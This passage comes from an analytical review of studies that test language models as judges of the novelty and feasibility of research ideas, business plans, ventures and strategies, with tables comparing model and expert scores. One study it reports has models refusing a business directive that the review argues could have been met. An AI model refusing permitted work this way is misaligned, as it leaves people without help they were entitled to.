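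The investors agreed less with one another (intraclass correlation, or ICC, of 0.25) than the model did with their average (0.51), though using an average favours the model. With about four investors per plan, an ICC of 0.25 gives their average a reliability of about 0.57. Another investor would therefore correlate with that average at about 0.38, and a perfect judge at about 0.75. Although the model is old, it matched the average better than another investor would, at least on the overall score.

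Csaszar and colleagues also report the relationship for each category in the rubric. The scores are standardized, so each figure is roughly comparable to a correlation, with a margin of error of about 0.16.

| Category | Relationship between GPT-3.5's and investors' scores |
|---|---|
| Financials | 0.57 |
| Team | 0.46 |
| Execution plan | 0.40 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.38 |
| Long-run viability | 0.35 |
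| Writing | 0.30 |
| Market opportunity | 0.28 |
| Investment potential | 0.25 |
| Meeting customers' needs | 0.24 |
| Innovativeness | 0.21 |

Execution and viability, the two categories closest to feasibility, did better than innovativeness, although the margins of error overlap. Ruan and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because a hundred-word research idea has no room for the budget, timetable and founders' experience that a business plan can include.

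Agreement was generally highest in the categories that a reader can grade from the written plan and lower in those that depend on how customers and investors will react. This suggests that the 0.40 on execution may reflect agreement about which plans were complete rather than which ones the founders could carry out, since anyone would give a plan without a timetable a low execution grade.

### Executive decisions

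*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, on longer answers. Forty-seven business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on, such as whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Six models answered, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They rated it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities and checked it against 5 to 10 specific requirements that the question's author had listed. DeepSeek v4-Pro then did the same grading.

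| Model | Experts' grade | Judge's grade | Requirements met, experts | Requirements met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both measures. It exaggerated the differences between the models: its grades spanned 1.82 points, while the experts' spanned 1.10.

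The judge model also graded the top three models higher than the experts did, but marked fewer requirements as met. For GPT-5.5, its grade was 0.20 points higher than the experts' and the share of requirements it marked as met was 7.3 percentage points lower. Its grades apparently didn't depend much on whether an answer contained what the question's author considered essential.

The experts had the same problem to a lesser degree. For 33 questions, the authors wrote answers, which other experts graded blind. Those answers met 94.9 percent of the requirements, compared with 54.8 percent for Fable 5 on the same questions, but their general grade was 4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for Fable 5. The gap in requirements met is partly a result of the study's design, because the authors wrote the requirements themselves and revised each question until a test model met no more than 60 percent of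 them. Even so, an answer that omits nearly half of what one practitioner considers essential can get a 4 out of 5 from another.

For individual questions, Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The judge's preference ranking had a tau of 0.47 with an individual expert's, compared with 0.34 between two experts. Tau depends only on order, so stretching the scores can't change it, although Arnal and colleagues call the judge's higher tau an artifact of its exaggerated scores.

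A better explanation is that some models usually write better answers than others, which can also raise agreement on novelty. A judge that always ranked Fable 5 first, GPT-5.5 second and Mistral Large last without reading the answers would have a tau of about 0.4 with an individual expert, based on the average rank experts gave each model. That is higher than the experts' 0.34 and close to the actual judge's 0.47, so the judge may not agree with experts more than they agree with each other when all the strategies come from a single model.

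EuroExec's closest measure of feasibility is "actionability", which requires a realistic plan with a sequence of steps, dates and figures. Arnal and colleagues don't report the judge's actionability grades separately. The experts' actionability grades correlated at 0.82 with the average of their grades for the other four qualities, so those grades mostly reflected the experts' general opinion of the answer.

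Two experts can still differ widely on actionability. One gave a memo about the grocery chain a 5 and the other gave it a 2, though they nearly agreed on how many of the 8 requirements it met (2 and 1.5). The chain wanted to raise revenue from €12 billion to €14.4 billion in five years. The memo recommended improving the German stores and running a small Italian pilot, and assumed that existing business would grow by 2 to 3 percent a year. That growth would add €1.2 to €1.9 billion of the €2.4 billion needed. New stores and the pilot would have to supply the rest, but the memo doesn't estimate how many stores that would take or what they would cost. A reader could reasonably find the plan realistic or wishful, depending on whether they assume that the chain has good sites available.

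### What the description leaves out

A short description of a strategy usually omits the actor's resources and permissions, the timing, and how other people will respond, so each reader fills them in. In an invented example, a company imports 1,000 bicycles a year, worth €300 each, and the proposed strategy is "The tariff on finished bicycles is 10 percent and parts enter free, so import parts and assemble them here." Assembly takes an hour per bicycle and labour costs €20 an hour.

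| Per year | The company has a workshop | The company must rent one |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff avoided | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Assembly labour | −€20,000 | −€20,000 |
| Rent | €0 | −€15,000 |
| Result | €10,000 gain | €5,000 loss |

An expert who pictures a bicycle shop with its own mechanics will rate the strategy feasible, while one who pictures a warehouse will rate it infeasible, even though both have understood the plan and done the arithmetic correctly. Other details missing from the plan could reverse either rating: customs officers might treat a complete set of parts as a bicycle, the government might extend the tariff before the first shipment, or the manufacturer might refuse to sell its bicycles unassembled.

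Averaging ratings from more experts only measures how common each assumption is. If 70 percent of experts assume the company has a workshop, the average rating from even a hundred experts will lean towards feasible, which doesn't help a company that has only a warehouse.

Language models may also share assumptions with one another. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.55 to 0.62 among LLM judges on the feasibility of 900 ideas, far above the 0.12 between the two halves of Yu and colleagues' reviewers. The two studies used different ideas, so the comparison is loose. If LLM judges agree because they all assume the same typical company, a second model's approval adds little evidence to the first's.

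In their other experiment, Csaszar and colleagues took ten plans from a startup accelerator and gave GPT-3.5 only the founders' description of the problem. The model wrote the rest of each plan, including how to reach customers, with no other information about the founders' savings, skills or contacts. Evaluators with investment experience, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the model's plans slightly higher than the founders' own on execution and viability. Readers may therefore need to know little about the people who would carry out a plan to call it viable, and a plan can look easy to carry out because its author has ignored those people's constraints.

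Models can find such gaps when asked to. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) used 30 business scenarios, each containing three of four kinds of ambiguity, such as vague goals and missing facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 95.6 percent of the ambiguities. The models were told that exactly three kinds were present, so guessing would have scored 75 percent. When Gemini had to choose a course of action instead, it filled at least one gap with its own assumption. In a scenario about launching an AI companion, the outcome of an upcoming safety summit was unknown, but Gemini justified its choice partly by the summit's "likely outcomes", which it took to be stricter regulation.

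The study also included a directive to move half of a company's bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level, which its designers considered mathematically impossible. Gemini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused to proceed, GPT-5.1 objected but tried to redefine the goals, and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted the directive. The designers counted refusal as the best response. But the directive doesn't require the bottle sales to come from the same customers. The company could meet both targets if it found enough new buyers for its bottles, or if people who switched to tubes also kept buying bottles.

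## Scores compared with what happened later

If someone carries out a plan that a judge has graded, the result can show that the judge was right even where experts disagreed. Few studies have such results. The strongest one favours LLM judges, but its outcome is the amount of money a venture raised, which does not measure novelty and only partly measures feasibility.

### A tournament of 30 ventures

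In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people which of 30 US technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards products that founders want to make. All 30 campaigns began after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the results were known.

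The models, managers and investors all worked from the same project summaries, which were about 500 words each and left out the product's name and the amount already pledged. Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, pairing each of the 30 projects with every other in both orders. A project's number of wins determined its rank. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who made three comparisons each, and pooled their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without any software.

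The table shows how well four of the rankings matched the money raised. The intervals are calculated from the number of ventures, using the same transformation as for the medical hypotheses above.

| | Rank correlation with money raised | 95% interval | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.52 to 0.87 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 0.11 to 0.70 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 56% |
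| Weakest investor | 0.04 | −0.32 to 0.39 | 52% |

The intervals are wide because there were only 30 ventures. Gemini's lead over the best investor was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.063, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Its lead over the managers was much clearer (p = 0.001). The paper's introduction overstates the gap with the investors by giving the best investor's accuracy on pairs as roughly 60 percent instead of 67.

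Choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates how well the models did. But the average correlation across all 19, several of them small, was 0.51, still higher than the best investor's. In a second tournament, with 26 later projects and no human participants, Gemini reached 0.63 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, reached 0.69. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

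The investors had a harder format than the models because they had to sort 30 summaries at once, while each model wrote about 300 words on every pair. The format can't explain the managers' poor result, because the managers compared pairs, as the models did.

Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67. Pooling ten runs of the same model didn't help either, because the runs mostly repeat the same mistakes. Across four models, the average change in correlation was about −0.01.

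### What the money measures

The product category alone predicted much of the result. Thirteen of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software, and the eight that raised the most were all physical. Ranking every physical product above all the software, and ordering the projects at random within each group, would give an average correlation of about 0.54, which is higher than the best investor's. A rule like this is easy to find once the results are published, but it also works on the second set of projects, where it would average about 0.50, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5 mini.

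Gemini did more than apply this rule. In 221 pairs, one product is physical and the other is software, and in 214 pairs both products are of the same type. Even if Gemini ordered all 221 mixed pairs correctly, it had to order about 57 percent of the same-type pairs correctly to reach 79 percent overall. If it did only as well as the rule on the mixed pairs (192 of 221), it had to order about 71 percent of the same-type pairs correctly.

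Money raised is still a poor measure of whether a plan is workable. Backers pledge before they receive anything, and they rely largely on the founders' description. A modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684 towards a goal of $15,000, which shows that people wanted one, but not that it cleans well or that the founders could deliver it. An app about what police officers can and cannot do raised only $25, although it would probably not be hard to build.

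The outcome is the combined opinion of thousands of backers. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing may be well suited to predicting what the public will like, as Csaszar and colleagues also argue. The tournament provides little evidence about how well models judge a tax plan, which depends on how a court reads a statute.

A second measure in the tournament, closer to what an investor cares about, is the money raised by an evaluator's top five projects as a share of the money raised by the true top five. The managers scored 85 percent and the best investor scored 50 percent. However, two ventures raised 78 percent of the true top five's money, so the score depends mainly on whether an evaluator put both in its top five.

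### Dated assessments of untried claims

Nobody has tried most generated strategies, so their feasibility has to be judged by a standard other than outcomes. SFBench, the materials science test, also lacks outcome data, but its assessments have dates attached, so later results could be compared with them.

Ten specialists wrote the claims and scored their feasibility, and a second specialist then scored each claim independently. If the two disagreed about whether a claim was feasible, its writer revised the wording and, where the comments justified it, the score, and the second specialist scored it again. Fewer than 10 percent of the claims started from a language model's suggestion, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each reference answer is therefore one expert's reviewed opinion, and Costello and colleagues state that feasibility is an opinion, not a fact.

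Each assessment is dated, so a later discovery doesn't make it wrong. The judge may use only evidence available by that date, but whoever runs the test has to enforce this limit.

The models agreed with the reference scores less than the experts agreed with one another (0.74), but this comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The second specialists reached 0.74 only after the authors had responded to their comments, an exchange the models did not have. The specialists also aimed to write claims that language models would find hard, and practised on one in training sessions. The three models had to answer from memory, without searching the web. New experts reading the final claims would provide a fairer human baseline.

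SFBench also requires an explanation, which experts grade separately for soundness and completeness. Grading the explanation matters for strategies because a judge can correctly reject a plan for a reason unrelated to its real flaw.

### Ideas that researchers carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the research proposals from the 2024 experiment. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea from a topic they had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the method. Fifty-eight reviewers then graded the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

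The table compares these grades with those other reviewers had given the same ideas on paper. All scales run from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

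The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The final difference between the two groups is much less certain. It isn't significant on any measure when each idea counts once, which is the better test because reviews of the same paper aren't independent.

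Stricter reviewing of finished papers can't explain the gap, because the human ideas faced the same reviewers and their scores fell little except on the overall grade. The ideas were also assigned at random, not picked for their high grades, so the gap is unlikely to come from lucky grades that fell on a second reading.

One cause was that reviewers who read only the proposals tended to assume the methods would work. Another was that they gave credit for steps that were too slow or expensive to do. One AI proposal planned to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as potentially a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the proposal used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the paper for having no human evaluation. Researchers made this kind of replacement in six of the 24 AI ideas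 and none of the human ones. These replacements explain only a small part of the gap, because the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues left those six out.

The results also separate two parts of feasibility, whether someone can carry out an idea and whether it then works. Almost all the ideas could be carried out. Of the 66 researchers who started, only one stopped because the idea was too vague, and another 22 dropped out for personal reasons. But the AI ideas rarely achieved what they were meant to. Their average grade for effectiveness was 4.13, on a scale where 3 means mostly no better than existing methods and 5 means mixed results.

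The study tests the human ratings that other studies use as their standard, and didn't have an LLM judge predict these results. Within each group, the rank correlations between grades for the written ideas and grades after execution ran from −0.39 to 0.18. With so few ideas, a moderate positive correlation is still possible on most measures, and the grades for the written ideas are too noisy to predict anything well. The fall in average grades after execution is firmer evidence. A judge that perfectly reproduced the grades for the written ideas would also have overrated the AI ideas, by nearly two points on effectiveness.

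### Later publications as an outcome

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether ideas resembled papers that other people later published, which takes fewer resources than running experiments for 100 hours per idea. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote 200 machine learning ideas. It received a published paper and related literature from before June 2023 for half of them, and only the name of a topic for the rest. Jiang then compared every idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025.

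A paper matches an idea if the similarity between their numerical representations is at least 0.96. Each matching paper gets a score

h = 0.6c + 0.4v

where c is its citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper in the whole set gets 1 and the least cited gets 0, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The idea receives the highest h among its matches, or 0 if it has none. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged the ideas without seeing these scores. The table gives the rank correlations between its grades and the publication scores.

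| Judge's grade | Ideas written with literature | Ideas written without |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Feasibility | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Expected impact | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Overall | −0.08 | −0.12 |

With 100 ideas in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the −0.29 correlation runs from about −0.46 to −0.10. None of the correlations for ideas written without literature is statistically significant.

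Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The judge did give high overall grades to vague proposals, such as a game-theoretic framework for aligning multiple agents, which scored 8 out of 10 and matched no paper. But a good novelty judge would also produce the negative correlation, because the publication score is higher for ideas that many other people were about to have. The median score for ideas written with literature was 0.403, which probably consists of 0.4 for matching a paper at a leading conference and almost nothing for citations. An idea that resembles many papers has many chances to match one from a leading conference, while an unusual idea may match none and get 0. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity but considers it an acceptable tradeoff for measuring whether ideas anticipate research trends.

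The problem is hard to avoid because an idea's novelty depends on what existed when someone proposed it, and nothing that happens later can change that. Later events can show that the idea was useful, popular or ahead of its time. The positive correlation with feasibility makes more sense, since researchers can only publish work they managed to do. But it is weaker evidence, because it is one of eight correlations tested and appears in only one of the two groups.

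The matching may also depend on wording. Nearly all the similarities in this field fall between 0.91 and 0.98, and at a threshold of 0.93 almost every idea matched something. A model that has just read several papers is likely to use their vocabulary, which could make its ideas score as more similar to later papers even if they are no better.

### Outcomes in the training data

A model whose training data included the result can recall it instead of predicting it. If a judge recalls the outcomes of 30 percent of the pairs in a test and picks at random on the rest, it will get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65 percent, right. That is close to the best investor's score in the tournament, even though the judge has no ability to predict outcomes.

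Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months after the date from which HindSight counted papers as future ones. The model could therefore have been trained on papers that it then got credit for anticipating. Jiang describes the six months as a safety margin, but they would be one only if the training data had ended before that date. One of the paper's examples of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation method that appeared within those six months, in August 2023.

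The judge, Qwen3-32B, is even newer. It came out in 2025, and its training data may include many of the papers that ideas were matched against. If it recognized an idea from one of those papers, it could reasonably give the idea a low novelty score, which would also make the correlation with novelty negative.

The tournament avoids leakage only for the models that took part. Csaszar and colleagues have published the projects' names and the amounts they raised, so later models may be trained on the results. Testing each new judge properly therefore requires new ventures. For strategies, a test could ask models to predict the outcomes of court cases that are still undecided, since the outcomes of well-known cases may be in their training data.

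### Strategies that never get a clear result

All these outcomes come from plans that someone tried. If a researcher carries out only the 20 strategies that a judge graded highest out of 100, she learns how many of those approvals were mistaken, but not how many of the 80 rejected strategies were good. Random assignment, as in the execution study, avoids this problem. Also trying a few of the rejected strategies, chosen at random, could give part of the same benefit.

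The result also depends on who carries out the plan. Researchers working on AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for those working on human ideas. This could mean that the AI ideas were simpler or that they got less effort, although reviewers rated both groups' papers as almost equally faithful to the original ideas. Researchers also repaired plans as they went. When one AI proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist, the researcher dropped the dataset, but a small firm with less expertise might have given up.

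Legal strategies are also hard to judge by outcomes because a plan can succeed without anyone checking whether the rules allow it. A taxpayer who uses a doubtful plan and is never audited keeps the money, even though no court has ruled on the plan's mechanism. A passenger who skips the last leg of her flight likewise succeeds if the airline doesn't notice. These outcomes show whether people get away with a plan, which may be what the user wants to know, but they provide little evidence that the rules allow it.

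### Why judges can do better against outcomes than against ratings

A judge can predict results well and still disagree with experts if the experts predict badly. Gemini's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the money raised, while the best investor's correlated at 0.45 and the weakest's at 0.04. If their errors were unrelated, Gemini's ranking would be expected to correlate at about 0.33 (0.74 × 0.45) with the best investor's and 0.03 (0.74 × 0.04) with the weakest's. Measured against either investor, Gemini would look like a poor judge. The actual correlations between the investors and the best models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58, similar to many of the results in the rating studies. So the 0.52 correlation reported earlier between GPT-3.5's and investors' grades for business plans doesn't show how well either would have predicted success.

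A judge whose scores correlate poorly with the experts' scores may be better than the experts, or it may be grading at random. We can only distinguish these cases by comparing the scores with what happened later, and there is no later outcome that measures novelty.

The ventures were also easier to tell apart than the strategies in most batches. They raised between $10 and $481,926, and only 5 percent of pairs were within $100 of each other. In the second tournament, where 15 percent of pairs were that close, the correlations were generally lower.

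Finally, the models in the tournament had to pick the better of two projects, and each question had a definite answer. They gave no grades, so the results can't show whether they were lenient like the models in the rating studies. Only 11 of the 30 projects reached their funding goal, and Gemini's 0.74 doesn't show whether it would have approved only those 11 or all 30.

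## Experiments that change the judge's prompt, evidence or format

Most of the studies above tested each judge with a single prompt, so they can't show whether another wording would have changed the result. Wording mattered in the tax study, where asking models whether a plan was "viable" instead of "correct" led them to approve broken strategies. Three studies from 2026 kept the proposals fixed and changed what the judge was asked or shown.

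### Novelty labels from peer reviews

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) needed ideas whose novelty was already known, so they used papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Because ICLR no longer asks reviewers for a novelty score, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the written reviews for passages that praised or disputed a paper's originality. A PhD student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

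A submission counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. It counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with ratings in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. The judges read only the abstracts, without the experimental results.

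The researchers built two sets of 154 pairs. In the human-only set, each novel idea is paired with a less novel submission from the same area. In the other set, it is paired with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of the research area and an instruction to write a novel idea. Nobody labelled the generated ideas, and the researchers assumed that each was less novel than the highly rated paper it was paired with.

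The judges were six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all since superseded. Each judge compared every pair of ideas six times, three in each order, because judges can favour an idea for its position. The idea with more votes won, and an even split was a tie. The judges also graded each idea on its own, answering three times whether it was novel enough for a top conference, and the majority answer counted. The reference prompt included a definition of novelty and an instruction not to credit a haphazard combination of familiar methods. The researchers then changed one feature of the set-up at a time.

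With the reference prompt, the judges picked the right idea in 74 to 84 percent of the human-only pairs and in 40 to 86 percent of the pairs with a generated idea. Each human-only pair combines ideas from opposite ends of the ratings, so judges would probably do worse on ordinary submissions.

### One deleted statement

One alternative prompt tells the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asks which one they found novel. Another leaves out the reviewers and asks which idea is novel. The table shows the results for two of the judges, with counts calculated from the published accuracies and tie rates.

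| Judge and type of pair | With the statement about reviewers | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, two human ideas | 128 right, 7 tied, 19 wrong | 117 right, 7 tied, 30 wrong |
| GPT-5.4, one human and one generated | 144 right, 4 tied, 6 wrong | 63 right, 15 tied, 76 wrong |
| Opus 4.6, two human ideas | 121 right, 17 tied, 16 wrong | 89 right, 55 tied, 10 wrong |
| Opus 4.6, one human and one generated | 154 right, 0 tied, 0 wrong | 112 right, 41 tied, 1 wrong |

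On the pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.5 to 40.9 percent. Its verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8 percent).

This result shows that the judge is unstable even if many of the labels are wrong. When two prompts give the same verdict on a pair, both are right or both are wrong, whatever the correct answer is. Their accuracies can therefore differ only because of pairs on which their verdicts differ:

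difference in accuracy ≤ share of pairs with different verdicts

A 52.6-point gap in accuracy means that at least 52.6 percent of the verdicts changed. The two prompts produced different verdicts on 86 of the 154 pairs. Relabelling the ideas would change the two accuracies but not these disagreements, and at most one of the two verdicts on each of the 86 pairs can be right. Even with the most favourable labels, the two prompts' average accuracy could therefore be no more than (68 + 86/2) / 154, or about 72 percent.

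Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a change this large. When GPT-5.4 used the reference prompt and judged each pair only once in each order, its two answers conflicted on 9.7 percent of the pairs.

Unlike GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 lost accuracy almost entirely through ties after the same deletion, and it made only one wrong choice on the pairs with a generated idea. A researcher who passes ties to an expert would lose little with Opus 4.6 but would get 76 confident wrong answers from GPT-5.4. If she had tested the judges only on human ideas, she would have chosen the wrong one for this prompt, because GPT-5.4 looked steadier on those.

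The statement about reviewers may have helped the judges recognize which idea came from a real paper, but that isn't the same as judging novelty. No reviewer had read the generated ideas, so the question encourages judges to choose whichever text looks more like a conference submission. With the statement, Opus 4.6 was right on every pair that contained a generated idea but on only 79 percent of the human-only pairs.

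Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether writing style was responsible by rewriting every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The gap grew, with GPT-5.4 choosing the human idea in 90 percent of pairs with the statement and 22 percent without it. This makes style an unlikely explanation, but a judge could still recognize a real paper by how specific its method is. Mentioning reviewers isn't enough on its own. GPT-5.4 got only 92 of the 154 original pairs right when told that reviewers had judged one idea "more novel" than the other.

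If the judges were recognizing real papers, the better prompt would not help someone whose strategies all come from language models. A further experiment compared ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is closer to that situation. Sonnet 4.5, acting as the judge, preferred the Opus idea in 38 percent of pairs with the reference prompt and in 67 percent with the statement about reviewers. (Ties count as no preference for Opus, so Sonnet's ideas did not necessarily win the other 62 percent.) Someone could therefore support or dispute a claim that a system produces more novel ideas by choosing between the two prompts.

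Each prompt change altered 13 to 25 percent of the OpenAI judges' verdicts, but the changes largely cancelled out, so the totals moved by at most about 7 points. A stable total may be enough to compare two systems, but not to choose individual strategies. Some of these pairs may contain two equally novel ideas, in which case a changed verdict does little harm.

### The same model as a strict or lenient judge

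Deleting three cautions from the reference prompt, including its warning about familiar combinations, lowered every judge's accuracy by 6 to 21 points on pairs with a generated idea, but made little difference to most judges on human-only pairs. This fits the complaint by experts in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study that generated questions were often narrow and obvious. Judges may need an explicit instruction to penalize those flaws.

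For ideas graded one at a time, the same deletion helped some judges and harmed others. On the set with generated ideas, it raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 (the average F1 for the two verdicts) from 70.5 to 77.5 and lowered Opus 4.5's from 78.4 to 70.3. GPT-5.4 could benefit because its standard was already too strict. The counts below are calculated from GPT-5.4's published scores for each verdict.

| How GPT-5.4 judged | Human ideas called novel (of 154) | Generated ideas called novel (of 154) | Macro-F1 |
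|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt | 70 | 0 | 70.5 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 88 | 3 | 76.6 |
| Five related abstracts added | 81 | 8 | 72.5 |
| AI Scientist's novelty checker | 23 | 0 | 48.1 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 142 | 117 | 52.6 |

One model rated between 7 and 84 percent of ideas as novel, depending on the judging procedure, so leniency is not a fixed property of a model. With the reference prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected all the generated ideas, but also more than half of the papers that reviewers had praised for originality.

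The last two rows show systems built to check novelty. The AI Scientist's checker searches the literature repeatedly until it reaches a verdict, while Idea Novelty Checker collects papers, narrows them to the ten most relevant and compares the idea with those. Sternlicht and colleagues ran both checkers with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The cheapest prompted judge, which used low reasoning effort and no search, scored 8 to 29 points higher than the checkers in every test and cost up to 32 times less.

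The two checkers in the table failed in opposite ways with GPT-5.4. The AI Scientist's checker rejected nearly everything, while Idea Novelty Checker approved most of the generated ideas. Some of those approvals may be correct by Idea Novelty Checker's own definition of novelty, which requires much less than a top conference does. Four of its creators also worked on the study that tested it, so rivalry is unlikely to explain its poor result.

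More reasoning did not reliably help the judges. Switching from high to low reasoning effort lowered scores by at most 7 points, and GPT-5.4 scored higher at low effort. Rewriting the ideas as short plans lowered GPT-5.4's macro-F1 by about 8 points on the set with generated ideas but barely affected Opus 4.6, so a judge tested on abstracts needs to be tested on plans before it grades them.

### How retrieved papers can mislead a judge

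A model can't recognize a precedent that it has never read or doesn't recall, but related papers may supply it. Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five retrieved abstracts for each idea. The largest gain in accuracy was 16 points, for Opus 4.5 on the pairs with a generated idea, where it had 15 fewer ties and 9 fewer wrong choices. Several other judges gained less, and only in some tests. Retrieval significantly lowered accuracy in some tests with ideas from other models.

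When GPT-5.4 graded single ideas from the set that included generated ideas, the abstracts led it to correct 25 wrong verdicts but also to get 22 wrong that it had otherwise got right. The average effect was therefore small, even though many verdicts changed. The researchers read ten of the 22 newly wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of failure.

In one case, the judge dismissed a new combination because its parts were known. The idea combined two established ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4's output described the parts as not new but credited the combination, as the reviewers had. When the model was given separate papers on the two parts, its output described the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This error would be a serious problem in judging strategies, which often use familiar parts. For example,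 the apparently novel tax plan from o1-preview reused the components of a known strategy.

In the other kind of failure, the judge rated an idea as new because the retrieved papers didn't contain a precedent. One generated idea was to learn about taste and smell from images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first dismissed it as "a broad composition of known components". It then read five abstracts, found that none covered the whole proposal, and changed its verdict to novel.

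The prompt probably encouraged the second error. It defined novelty "in relation to the provided related work", which may have led the judge to disregard what it had learned in training. The search also excluded papers from roughly the six months before the conference deadline, to keep out early versions of the ideas being judged, so the judge couldn't see precedents from those months that reviewers could cite.

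GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, reached a macro-F1 of 78. It scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 with the usual five abstracts and cost ten times as much. Because the two judges are different models, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra searching.

### The case for searching anyway

*Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest argument for a literature search. The paper, which introduces Idea Novelty Checker, points out that judges without access to relevant literature often call well-documented ideas new, especially when the wording is unfamiliar. Keyword searches can miss the same precedents. The paper also describes a flaw in the AI Scientist's original checker, which counted an idea as novel by default if it reached no decision.

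Their own system searches for papers using keywords, likely titles and the idea's full text. It keeps the 100 papers whose numerical representations are closest to the idea's, and a language model then picks ten by comparing purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. A final judge reads the ten papers alongside examples labelled by people. It calls an idea novel if the idea differs from every paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies them in a new field.

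This definition is easy to apply, but it counts ideas as novel even if they have no new mechanism. For example, hidden-city ticketing would count as novel if somebody used it for trains.

To develop the definition, two of the researchers labelled 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, and reached a kappa of 0.64. They found that the retrieved papers were often not sufficient and that they were drawing on outside knowledge. In a second round, they used two categories and relied only on the retrieved papers, and kappa was 0.68. The increase is small for samples of this size, and the two rounds used mostly different ideas. In four of the eight disagreements in the second round, one researcher had overlooked a detail in a paper.

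The two rounds produced 67 ideas with agreed labels, and 32 of them served as the test set. Shahid and colleagues report about 13 percent higher agreement than existing approaches, but on 32 ideas a gain of that size could come from about four verdicts. They also gave the competing prompts the same ten papers, so this comparison doesn't test whether the search finds the right precedent. The labels depend on those papers as well, because the people labelling an idea were supposed to ignore any precedent the search had missed.

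Sternlicht and colleagues' experiment is biased in the other direction because its labels reflect what ICLR reviewers thought. If a search found an obscure precedent that every reviewer had missed, the judge's correct answer would be marked wrong. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found copied ideas only because they looked for the sources. Poor agreement with reviewers is therefore a reason to treat the retrieved papers as leads and keep the judge's verdict separate from them, but not a good reason to stop searching.

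The timing of a search also matters. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), Google's AI Co-Scientist first reviews hypotheses using only the model's memory and discards those it considers not novel, then searches the literature to review the rest more fully. The search can identify known ideas that the first review missed, but can't recover new ideas it wrongly discarded.

### Tests that add or remove prior work

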